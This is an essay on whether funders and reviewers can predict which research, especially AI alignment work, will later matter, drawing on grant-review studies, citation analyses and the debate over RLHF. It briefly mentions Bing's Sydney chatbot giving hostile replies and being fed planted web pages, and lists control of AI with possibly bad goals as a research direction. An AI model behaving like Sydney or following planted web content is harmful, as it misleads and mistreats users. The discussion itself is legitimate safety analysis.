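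Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that runs most of these reviews, don't think citations can show whether reviewers picked the research that later mattered. NIH often negotiates changes to a project before funding it, so the project that reviewers scored is often not the one the scientists carried out. Authors also tend to cite whatever supports their argument, and some studies with more than 1,000 citations have not held up. Citations are an even worse measure for alignment research, because a paper on catching deception in AI systems could collect thousands of them without anyone using it to prevent harm.

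### Would another panel agree?

If reviewers can't agree on which proposal is better, they can't all be good at predicting which one will matter. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) replicated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written comments. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on who read the application than on what it proposed. However, NIH had eventually funded all the proposals, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, so the reviewers were trying to tell excellent ones from good ones, which may have made agreement harder.

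Discussion may only hide how little reviewers agree. Slides on the research, presented at NIH (2017), report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Individual reviewers scored 0.08. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them, so each panel had reached a consensus that other panels didn't share. If the funder invites five colleagues to imagine 2040 with her, they may well end up agreeing, but that would give her little reason to trust their judgment.

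Reviewers agree more at some funders than at others. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among experts rating applications for the EU's Marie Curie grants. But reviewers often agree least about the top-scoring applications, where agreement would be most useful. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82 percent of the time on whether a poorer application cleared a hypothetical funding line, but only 33 to 35 percent for the top-scoring applications. Greater expertise didn't improve agreement.

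Finding better experts may not generally reduce disagreement between reviewers. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?*. Only 3 percent of the variation in disagreement came from stable tendencies of particular reviewers. About 24 percent came from some applications being more divisive than others, and 55 percent was unexplained. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members did.

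Averaging more opinions does reduce the noise. Suppose r is the reliability of one reviewer's score, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications themselves. The average of k reviewers then has a reliability of:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Hesselberg and colleagues cite earlier estimates of r, the reliability of a single reviewer's score, between 0.17 and 0.37. If r is 0.29, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.55, and it takes eight reviewers to exceed 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. A funder who works alone has only the reliability of her own judgment, which may be higher or lower than 0.29.

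But reliable scores can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, point out that two committees could agree perfectly and still choose badly if both picked papers by counting the references. Eight reviewers could likewise agree on bad choices if they share a fashionable idea of what 2040 will need.

### The NeurIPS experiment

Cortes and Lawrence ran the best-known test of reviewer agreement in AI. In 2014, as programme chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, they sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

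*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat in 2021 with 882 papers, after the conference had grown more than fivefold. The committees disagreed on 23 percent of the papers, and again about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review had been rerun. Accepting only the very best papers would have made the selection less consistent. One set of committees recommended 29 papers for extra prominence, as talks or "spotlights", and the other recommended 25, with only 3 in common.

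These reviewers judged finished papers, which should be easier than judging plans. Even co-authors ranking papers they had written together disagreed about which was better around a third of the time.

Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. They found all 414 accepted papers and 680 of the rejected ones.

| What reviewers scored in 2014 | Papers | Correlation with later citations |
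|---|---|---|
| Quality | Accepted | 0.05 |
| Potential for major impact | Accepted | 0.16 |
| Confidence in their own review | Accepted | 0.25 |
| Quality | Rejected | 0.22 |

The figure of 0.05 is too small to distinguish from zero, so quality scores had no detectable relationship with later influence among accepted papers. They had a weak one among rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. Reviewers also rejected some very strong papers, the most cited of which has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

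Of the measures in these studies, the impact score is the closest to the history-book test. Reviewers had to say whether a paper was different enough to have a major impact on some part of the field, regardless of its quality. This question seemed to work better than the general one, but restricted range may explain the difference. The committees had chosen papers mainly for quality, which would have shrunk the correlation for quality more than the one for impact. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* also suggests that restricted range explains the 0.05.

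Even if the impact question was better, it predicted citations weakly, with a correlation of 0.16 that accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better, though nobody meant it as a forecast. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clearly written papers are easier to review and also attract more citations. The funder might likewise find a clear proposal easier to picture in a history book, in which case she would partly be judging the writing.

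### The lone enthusiast

Average scores might miss research that later matters, if such research looks brilliant to one reviewer and wrong to everyone else. Some funders therefore give each reviewer a "golden ticket", the right to fund one proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. A funder is in much the same position as that reviewer when she can imagine a proposal earning a chapter in a future history of the field and none of her colleagues can.

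Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers that another machine-learning conference, ICLR, had rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had had room for 10 percent more papers, choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores would have beaten a random draw by 6.6 percentile points in citation rank after two years. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than the random draw. Wang also compared pairs of papers with the same average score, where only one paper had a reviewer who thought it good enough to accept. The two groups had almost identical later citations.

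This is evidence against trusting a single reviewer's vision, but it isn't decisive. Wang could trace citations for only 70 percent of the rejected papers, and inferred reviewers' enthusiasm from their scores. A reviewer with one real ticket might use it more carefully. The comparison also uses average citations, so a reviewer whose favourites fail nine times and transform the field the tenth could look ordinary and still be worth listening to.

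Papers may also contain clues that human reviewers miss. *ReviewGuard* (2026) describes an AI reviewer tested on the 1,000 most-cited papers among those published after reviewers had rejected them. Its ratings matched the order of later citations better than the human reviewers' ratings did, including on papers from after its training cut-off. But the test included only papers that had become well cited. Picking those papers out of all the rejected ones is harder, and closer to what funders have to do.

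### Going back to see what happened

Few funders ask experts to assess what came of their old grants. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds ambitious basic research, has done so on a large scale. The ERC Executive Agency's *The ERC pioneering years* (2024) covers a random sample of about 40 percent of the completed projects from the ERC's 2007–2013 programme. About two years after each project ended, a panel read and graded its results. The panels rated 20 percent of the projects as scientific breakthroughs, 58 percent as major advances, 20 percent as incremental, and 2 percent as making no appreciable contribution.

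The agency concludes that its selection process worked. The grades are impressive, but they can't show that reviewers chose well, because nobody graded the rejected applicants. If 20 percent of those applicants would also have produced breakthroughs, the panels chose no better than chance. Evaluators did not grade projects they had helped to select, though many had served on other ERC panels.

The number of grants per year rose from nearly 300 in 2007 to 900 in 2013, but the share of breakthroughs stayed about the same. The agency uses this to argue for a bigger budget, taking it to mean that Europe had more excellent projects than the agency could fund. It may also mean that the panels couldn't tell which excellent projects would be breakthroughs. If they could, they would have funded the best ones first, and the share would have fallen as the number of grants grew, unless the applicants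 were also improving.

Hindsight also affects the evaluators' explanations. They rated most of the breakthroughs as high-risk, high-gain research, and they named overambition as the most common specific reason for weak results. They knew how each project had turned out, so they may have judged the same boldness differently depending on the result.

### Two famous mistakes

The most common complaint about science funding is that reviewers reject new ideas, and some evidence supports it. Wang cites a review of 105 studies, which found that the clearest documented effect of grant review was a bias against innovative work. Wang also cites a 2025 study by Azoulay and Greenblatt, in which NIH reviewers appeared to penalise scientists for changing direction.

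Katalin Karikó is now the standard example of a scientist whom funders rejected and whose research later mattered. At the University of Pennsylvania in the 1990s, she repeatedly applied for grants to develop treatments based on messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries a cell's instructions for making proteins. Reviewers turned her down, and in 1995 the university demoted her. Most of what is known about the reviewers' reasons comes from Karikó and journalists, but the main doubts about mRNA at the time were that it broke down quickly and caused inflammation. In effect, the reviewers predicted that mRNA would not make a practical medicine.

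They had good grounds. In 2005, Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman showed that altering one of mRNA's building blocks greatly reduced the immune reaction, and their paper acknowledges NIH grants. The Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines against Covid-19 used a modification of this kind, and the two scientists won a Nobel Prize in 2023. To predict all this, a reviewer in 1995 would have had to foresee the chemical fix, the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells, and a pandemic. Without foreseeing any of these, the reviewer could still have asked whether working on the known problems was worth a modest sum.

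The applied mathematician James Lighthill made a more explicit forecast. Britain's Science Research Council asked him for an outsider's view of AI and published his report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, in 1973. He saw a future for practical automation and for computer models of the brain, but little for the general-purpose robots that were supposed to connect the two. His main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has 10 options at each step, it faces 100,000 possible sequences after 5 steps and 10 billion after 10, so a method that works on a toy problem can fail on a real one.

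British funding for AI then shrank, and research continued at only a few universities until a government programme revived it in 1983. For a decade or so, Lighthill looked more right than wrong, because the obstacle was real and the researchers he criticised had promised too much. Fifty years on, his pessimism about general-purpose systems looks badly mistaken, because programs that learn from large amounts of data got around much of the obstacle. A historian writing in 1985 would have judged him much more favourably than one writing today, so it matters that the funder chose 2040 and not 2060.

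### Two famous successes

In 1932, another mathematician, Warren Weaver, took charge of the natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation. He predicted that the tools of physics and chemistry would soon transform biology, and in 1938 he called the new field "molecular biology". He could point to techniques that already worked, such as X-ray diffraction, which reveals how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. The foundation backed many researchers, including Linus Pauling in California and Max Perutz in Cambridge, and the field did transform biology. The geneticist George Beadle later counted 18 Nobel laureates in molecular biology between 1954 and 1965, and found that 15 had received Rockefeller support.

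That count, like a success story that includes agenda A, lacks a comparison group. It gives the share of winners who had Rockefeller money, but not the share among similar scientists who never won anything. The historian Pnina Abir-Am has questioned how much credit the foundation deserves. Weaver also got some details wrong. He had presented the programme to the trustees partly as a way to understand and control human behaviour, which it did not become. Much of the work focused on proteins, which most biologists then expected to explain heredity, but genes turned out to be made of DNA.

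The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) made a smaller bet in 2004, when it started a programme on neural networks led by Geoffrey Hinton. Most machine-learning researchers had lost interest in the subject by then. The programme's members, who included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, pointed to the brain as evidence that layered networks can learn, and CIFAR bet that they would make faster progress if they met regularly. In 2012, Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network. Neural networks soon became the dominant approach in the field, and Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

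CIFAR was right about the people and the general direction, but less so about the method. Much of what excited the group early on was training a network one layer at a time on unlabelled data. The 2012 network skipped this step and learned directly from more than a million labelled images, using graphics chips designed for video games. A group in Switzerland was already winning image-recognition contests with similar networks in 2011. The shift to these networks would probably have come fairly soon without CIFAR, so CIFAR may have made less difference than it gets credit for.

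Weaver and CIFAR succeeded by choosing a broad direction and paying capable people to pursue it for many years, not by ranking individual projects accurately. They could succeed even if they were wrong about which technique would win. Their money also helped produce the success they had predicted, so foresight alone doesn't explain the result. These cases give some support for funding interpretability as a whole, but less for choosing between an interpretability team and a testing team based on two proposals.

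### The cases nobody tells

Famous cases can't show how well funders pick research, because people remember those cases for how they turned out. Suppose an agency can fund 100 of 1,000 applications, and 20 of the 1,000 will matter. A lottery would fund 2 of those 20 on average. An excellent panel might fund 10, five times as many.

That panel still rejected 10 projects that went on to matter, and 90 of the 100 it funded did not matter. A book about its 10 successful grants, or about its 10 mistaken rejections, would leave out the 90 grants that led to little and the 890 rejected applications that would have led to little too. Studies that start from well-known innovations and trace their origins also leave out the projects that led to little. To judge Karikó's reviewers, someone would have to collect the other applications from the 1990s that drew similar objections and count how many led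 to anything.

### Sleeping beauties

Citation studies avoid some of this bias because they can start with every paper published in a given year. The bibliometrician Anthony van Raan coined the term "sleeping beauties" for papers that attract little attention for years and then a great deal. One of the best known is a 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on a puzzle in quantum mechanics. Its citations rose sharply decades later, when physicists became interested in using entangled particles to process information.

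Papers recognized late are very rare by a strict definition. Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs (2003) examined about 450,000 papers from 1980 and found 60, roughly 1 in 7,500, that other scientists barely cited at first and cited heavily later. But most papers never become important, so the share of important papers that were recognized late is a more useful figure. If the top 1 percent count as important, the 60 make up about 1.3 percent of those 4,500 papers. That is too few to excuse most of the reviewers' misses.

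A looser definition gives a different impression. Ke and colleagues (2015) scored 22 million papers by how late their recognition came. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year, and measured how far it fell below that line in between:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. A paper with 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 citations in successive years follows the line exactly and scores 0. One with 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 scores 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. Ke and colleagues found no natural gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Recognition comes slightly late for many papers, and a few go largely unnoticed for most of a century.

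Both counts include only papers that other scientists eventually noticed. They also measure when that attention began, which may be long before or after a paper did any good. One reason alignment research in particular may go unnoticed for years is that engineers can't use a method for supervising a future AI system until somebody builds that system. A funder who checks after two years, as Wang did with the ICLR papers, may be unable to tell a paper that will matter in 2040 from one that never will.

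## Do people agree on what mattered once the results are known?

Even if the funder waits until 2040 to check her choice, she will still have to decide which research mattered, and people often disagree about that long after the results are known. In the 1960s, two US government agencies traced new technology back to the research behind it and credited almost opposite kinds of work. Alignment researchers still argue over whether RLHF, the best-known technique from their field, did more good than harm.

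If the real historians of 2040 will disagree about which research mattered, the funder has no single verdict to predict. The historian she imagines will probably take the side she already favours.

### Tracing weapons back to research

In the mid-1960s, the US Defense Department wanted to know how much its newest weapons owed to recent research. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969) describes what its investigators did:

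1. A team of specialists took one system, such as the Polaris missile, and compared it with an older system that did roughly the same job.
2. They listed the science and technology in the new system that the older one hadn't used.
3. They traced each item back to one or more "events". An event was a new idea together with the work that first tested it.
4. They recorded who had done the work, who had paid for it, and why.

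The teams had about three months for each of 20 systems. They looked only at work done since the Second World War and identified 710 events. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, classed 91 percent of the events as technology and 9 percent as science. Only 0.3 percent, about two events, came from undirected research, which aims to expand knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem.

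The results also suited the department. It had directly or indirectly supported the work behind 95 percent of the knowledge it used, although industry and other agencies had spent more than a third of the money in the same areas. Sixty-one percent of the events had started with the requirements of a specific system, which suggested that research gets used more when somebody has a definite problem to solve.

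Many scientists were unhappy with this. *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a news report from the time, said federal officials were already considering a similar study of basic research. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of that research, then commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). Its researchers traced the origins of five innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of studying molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas). They classified the events behind each innovation as research with no practical mission, research with a mission, or development.

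| | Defense Department study | National Science Foundation study |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 military systems | 5 civilian innovations |
| Events | 710 | About 340 |
| How far back | 1945 | The 1850s |
| Undirected or non-mission research | 0.3% | About 70% |
| Everything else | 99.7% | About 30% |

Each agency's study credited the kind of research that agency funded. The investigators could get these results without cheating because they had made the most important choices before they counted anything.

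### Where the story starts

One such choice was how far back to look. In the TRACES histories, 70 percent of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with only 38 percent of the mission-oriented ones. A study that looked back only 20 years would miss most of the non-mission research.

Out of every 100 events, about 70 were non-mission, 20 were mission-oriented and 10 were development. A 20-year limit would keep 21 of the non-mission events and about 12 of the mission-oriented ones. If it also kept all 10 development events, the non-mission share would fall from 70 percent to about 48 percent. A 10-year limit would lower it to about 37 percent.

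Such a limit would leave out most of the history of ferrites, which begins with crystal chemistry in 1895, is busiest in the 1930s, and ends when computer makers start using them in the early 1950s. An investigator who started in 1945 would see only the last few years, when engineers were turning a known material into a product.

But even 37 percent is far more than 0.3 percent, so the starting date explains only part of the gap. The choice of cases probably explains much of the rest. A new torpedo is an improved version of an old one, and Project Hindsight's teams gave no credit for anything the old one already used, including the physics both depended on. The electron microscope was a much bigger break with what came before. It and matrix isolation are also tools that scientists built for research, so it isn't surprising that many scientists appear in their histories.

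The investigators also had to decide how much each event should count, and Project Hindsight counted them all equally. The invention of the transistor, one of its few science events, changed nearly every electronic device in the world but counted the same as an improvement to a single missile part. Weighting events by importance would have raised science's share, but the investigators would first have had to agree on each event's importance, which is what the count was meant to show.

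The Defense Department itself did not treat the result as a judgment on basic science. The report's preface says that the project had not examined the role of basic science, that basic researchers also educate the people who go on to invent things, and that a more exhaustive search would have found more events.

### A medical version

A similar dispute in medicine lasted longer. In 1976, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a study of the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease, such as open-heart surgery. With the help of many consultants, they chose 529 articles they judged essential to those advances. They found that 41 percent of the articles reported work that had nothing to do with the disease at the time, and 62 percent reported basic research.

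Supporters of basic research cited the second figure for decades. It depends heavily on how Comroe and Dripps defined "basic". They counted a study as basic if it tried to explain the mechanism behind what it observed, even if the subjects were patients. Project Hindsight's investigators, who classified research by its purpose, might have called some of the same studies directed research.

In 2003, Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason tried to repeat the study. They concluded that its method was not repeatable, reliable or valid, largely because it relied on personal judgments about which articles were essential. When they used citations to trace advances in newborn intensive care, basic research made up between 2 and 21 percent of the work. The answer can therefore change a lot when different people choose the cases and do the counting, though a result from another branch of medicine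 doesn't show that 62 percent was wrong for heart and lung disease.

The funder's imagined history has the same weakness. Suppose that in 2040 every AI company runs behavioural tests before releasing a model, and that the people who designed the tests got some of their ideas from early work on interpretability. A historian who starts the story in 2035 will credit the engineers who built the tests into the release process, while one who starts in 2015 will credit the interpretability researchers. They may recommend different grants even if they agree about every event.

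These studies also show only what engineers and doctors used, not what they would have done without it.

### The dispute over RLHF

The people who traced weapons and medicines at least agreed that the results were successes. With RLHF, they disagree even about that.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thought RLHF was the simplest plausible approach to alignment, though he expected simple versions to run into trouble because people can't always tell whether an action is good. Most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on human judgments was too expensive to be practical, so they had no interest in its deeper problems. He thought getting RLHF to work would remove that objection and help researchers move on to more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front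 of a human judge.

Christiano's critics reply that RLHF made chatbots useful enough to sell, which brought in money and competitors and so hastened the arrival of dangerous AI. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo makes the broadest version of this case. Alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all helped to build bigger language models and then added RLHF. Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about making AI more capable would have done very little differently in OpenAI's RLHF papers. Ngo adds that the more ambitious methods RLHF was supposed to lead to mostly never came.

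A funder who had used the history-book test in 2017 and predicted a chapter on RLHF would have been right. She still wouldn't have known whether to fund the work, because these people disagree about whether RLHF helped, even though they agree it was prominent. Evidence could settle some parts of their disagreement better than others.

### What did RLHF do to the models?

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released well before it, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. Christiano disagreed and thought ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to use and worked as a conversation, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good conversations,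 would have had a very similar effect.

How much RLHF improves on supervised training is a question of fact, and both sides have evidence. In the comparisons Christiano had seen, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had RLHF, was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, which had only supervised training. But commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* noted that the two models may have learned from different data. The supervised training also used the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, so by a broad definition of RLHF both models had it.

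Ngo relies on a more striking comparison, from OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, its first major language model trained with RLHF. OpenAI's human raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. RLHF is hard to call a minor improvement if it can make up for a hundredfold difference in size.

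One problem with this evidence, which the AI researcher Beth Barnes pointed out, is that the small model had trained on the judgments of such raters, so it had probably learned their particular tastes as well as how to give better answers. Ngo first replied that this didn't change the point much, but later accepted in the comments that it might bring the figure of one hundred "a long way down".

The other problem is that the small model may have beaten a version of GPT-3 that had no supervised training. Christiano claims that supervised training would have worked nearly as well as RLHF, so the comparison counts against him only if the big model had received supervised training. Ngo says in brackets that it had, but the sentence quoted from OpenAI mentions only GPT-3. If OpenAI used GPT-3 without supervised training, the result shows that some training on human examples and judgments helps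 a great deal, which Christiano never denied.

Both critics also mention Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which became notorious for hostile and bizarre replies. Habryka thought that Microsoft had used supervised training instead of RLHF, and that the result was a product nobody could sell. He said he was relying on another writer's guess about the training, but three years later Ngo presents that guess as fact. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find, so it faced attacks that ChatGPT at that time did not.

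Ngo quotes a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that may be better evidence. Hassabis had thought RLHF was too easy to work, but changed his mind when a team used it on a chatbot called Sparrow. "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot," he said. He was speaking from memory, but he had doubted the method and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its importance.

An experiment could largely settle this question. A company could take one base model, train one copy with RLHF and another with supervised examples that cost the same to collect, and let thousands of people use both without knowing which was which. Some of them should try to provoke bad behaviour, because a commenter on Habryka's argument warned that average scores on tests without hostile users don't show how a chatbot will behave with them. The experiment would measure how much RLHF improves a chatbot, but not how the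 public would have reacted to a slightly worse ChatGPT in 2022.

### What would have happened without it?

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT's effect on AI research equaled that of about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano at first called this unreasonable. Then Habryka explained that he was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. On that scale, $10 billion is an increase of 2 to 5 percent, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree.

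They then estimated how much sooner very capable AI would arrive as a result. Christiano thought that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed it by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka thought that ChatGPT had brought it forward by closer to 8 to 16 weeks, because much of the new money would go directly into the race to build general AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of four to eight, although they had seemed to disagree completely, and part of their argument had been about what "investment" meant.

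These figures are about ChatGPT, not RLHF. In a footnote added later, Christiano made a "wild" guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Comparing Habryka's 16 weeks with Christiano's few days therefore overstates their disagreement.

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano thought so, and gave the example of John Schulman, whose OpenAI team built ChatGPT. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had convinced him that the work was speeding up AI. Habryka would have found RLHF teams at organisations with no links to Christiano more convincing. DeepMind had trained Sparrow with RLHF before ChatGPT came out, but Geoffrey Irving, who led that work, had earlier worked on RLHF with Christiano at OpenAI. Anthropic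 had also used RLHF, but former OpenAI staff had founded it.

Ngo also argues, looking beyond RLHF, that alignment researchers at each company could tell themselves that someone else would build a chatbot if they didn't, but the people they had in mind were usually other alignment researchers with the same excuse.

Suppose three such groups are working on a technique, and any one of them would finish it at about the same time. If one group stops, the technique still arrives at about the same time, so each group's counterfactual contribution is close to zero. But if all three stop, it arrives two years later, so together they sped it up by two years. More evidence won't show which figure is right, because they are answers to different questions. A single funder should ask what her own grant changes, while a community deciding on its rules should ask what happens if everybody follows them.

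Another commenter used Christiano's defence against him, arguing that his work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that the main effect of most science is to make something happen sooner or in a different way. He added that even if the work did speed up AI, that harm still has to be weighed against the benefits.

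This reply seems right, but he also gave what he considers the best argument against the value of his work. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Alignment researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on ideas that didn't need such large models. This kind of hindsight is useful because it identifies a specific forecast that failed.

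Old emails and project plans could narrow this part of the dispute by showing how close other companies were to trying RLHF and why they hadn't. They couldn't settle it, because nobody can observe how 2017 to 2022 would have gone without RLHF.

### Was speeding things up bad?

People who agreed on how many weeks RLHF had sped up AI progress could still disagree about whether that was harmful. Christiano argued that holding back RLHF would create an "overhang", in which the public would underestimate AI for longer and progress would then be faster and more abrupt when companies realized what AI could do and rushed to invest. He also expects researchers to do most of the effective safety work when they have systems that are nearly dangerous.

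For example, suppose that without RLHF, AI comes close to being dangerous in 2036 and becomes dangerous in 2037. With RLHF, it comes close in 2034 and becomes dangerous in 2036. RLHF then makes AI dangerous a year sooner, but gives researchers two years instead of one to study nearly dangerous systems. Someone who thinks most useful safety work happens in that last stage will prefer the path with RLHF. Someone who thinks that early theoretical work matters more, or that governments need more time to act, will prefer the path without it.

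Ngo thinks people have stretched the overhang argument too far. It works only if something else will limit progress later, but safety researchers have used it to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness. If they speed up everything, nothing is left to limit progress. Some commenters replied that Ngo had misread the argument. They said nobody had denied that work done now would bring very capable AI sooner, and the claim was only that the final stage would be slower because fewer chips would exist when it began.

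Future researchers could test parts of this by counting how many useful safety results came from experiments on the most advanced systems of the time, though they would have to agree on which results were useful. But they couldn't learn from any study of RLHF how to weigh a higher risk of catastrophe against earlier cures for disease. One commenter on Ngo's essay thinks the rise of AI is good, and would presumably count the lost weeks as a gain. In the essay, Ngo warns against the kind of large-scale reasoning about consequences needed to judge whether speeding up AI was bad for the world overall, and so doesn't claim to know.

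### Can anyone judge their own work?

Ngo's main complaint is that reasoning about impact made it too easy for people to justify what they already wanted to do. For example, he remembers Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress would help prevent an overhang of unused computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have made such an overhang larger.

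Ngo also distrusts Christiano's defence of RLHF, partly because the original version did not mention ChatGPT, which had come out two months earlier and was the most obvious evidence against him. That is a fair criticism of the essay, but Christiano discussed ChatGPT at length in the comments, where he gave numbers and changed his mind about one of Habryka's numbers.

Ngo wants people in the field to treat any appeal to a very hard-to-check counterfactual as a rationalisation by default, unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity, for example by publicly criticising an employer. A commenter, Lukas, objected that this would rule out too many good plans. He would rather people did their honest best to compare outcomes, even though some would fool themselves. He also thought Ngo couldn't show that the reasoning had failed without estimating how large the harms were compared with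 the benefits.

Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising advanced AI, gave the most detailed reply. Marks accepted many of Ngo's examples of alignment research speeding up AI. He said he would have made the same choices in Christiano's place, so if those choices made things worse, he should change his own career. But he thought Ngo had assumed that the benefits were close to zero. Today's models mostly don't cause havoc, reason in text that people can read, and can help with tasks that have no simple score. Marks thinks things could easily have gone worse on all three.

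He also defended RLHF as a scientific baseline. If researchers had skipped it and gone straight to debate, and debate had seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether the debating helped or whether any training on human judgments would have done as well.

Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of that to luck. Marks accepted that it matters whether luck or useful work was responsible. Neither had a way to tell which it was, and the funder will have the same problem in 2040 if things go well.

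People did settle some smaller points, because they had kept records. Ngo had criticised Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, for being unwilling to hold back an influential OpenAI paper on how language models improve with size. Ngo withdrew the criticism after commenters produced evidence that the paper had stayed unpublished for about six months and that Amodei had opposed releasing it.

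Someone else said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the sternest critics of mainstream alignment research, had praised an early paper on RLHF when it came out. Ngo called this surprising and useful evidence. It made him a little less inclined to think that RLHF had gone wrong in a predictable way, and a little more inclined to see it as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight. Another commenter later corrected the claim, saying that Yudkowsky had praised a follow-up paper, mainly because its researchers had measured how their method broke down when they pushed it too hard.

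## How have alignment researchers' picks fared so far?

Alignment researchers have made forecasts about their field that people can now begin to check. McLean's interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, are the closest thing to a recorded use of the history-book test. The experts' favourite research directions included both of the funder's candidates, interpretability and behavioural tests. By late 2026 Anthropic was using both in its safety assessments, although interpretability had helped in a more modest way than many of its supporters had hoped.

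None of this can show that the history-book test is a good way to rank research, because a few years is too short to judge work on AI systems that don't exist yet, and no control group chose research directions in some other way. But we can already see where some of the guesses went wrong, and why.

### Seventeen imagined successes

McLean asked the experts to imagine a future in which the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and to say what the community had done. This wording improves on the funder's by excluding futures that would have gone well anyway, which can make up most of the good futures people picture. But the question is about the community as a whole, so an expert could describe a success without saying which part of the effort had been necessary.

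McLean also asked a plainer question about which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most.

| Question | What experts named (number of experts) |
|---|---|
| What prevented the catastrophe? | Technical solutions (8), regulation (7), spreading a safety mindset (6), better basic understanding (4), slowing AI down (3) |
| What will reduce the risk most? | Mechanistic interpretability (6), behavioural evaluations (4), governance work (4), controlling AI systems whose goals may be bad (2) |

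These numbers aren't a vote count, because people could give several answers (so the first row adds up to 28) and McLean didn't raise every topic with everyone. An expert who never mentioned regulation may still have favoured it. Two experts were negative about interpretability and two said they were not enthusiastic about regulation, even though these were popular answers.

The sample was small and unusual. McLean chose people for their seniority, their variety of opinions and backgrounds, and how easy they were to reach. All already took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. Many of the experts criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, but nobody from MIRI was available. The questions also changed over the year, and people understood them in different ways.

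The interviews happened to come close to the comparison needed to test the method, because the same people imagined a success and then gave a plain judgment. Their favourites were much the same both times. Five of the eight who credited technical solutions meant safety tests, a category in which McLean includes interpretability, and governance was popular in both answers. Imagining success may therefore have added little, or it may have influenced the plain judgments, since it usually came first.

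The 17 experts' judgments were also not independent. Four of them thought that people in the field rely too much on the opinions of a few leaders. Daniel Filan, another interviewee, recalled that many people had once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because it was the exciting breakthrough of the time. By 2023 they expected it to resemble a language model. People who imagine how AI went well may similarly credit whatever research is exciting that year.

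With so few picks, luck is also hard to rule out. Suppose there are ten research directions, and three of them will turn out to matter. Someone who picks three at random has a 71 percent chance of getting at least one right and an 18 percent chance of getting at least two. Even if two of the experts' three favourites turned out to matter, that would be weak evidence of foresight.

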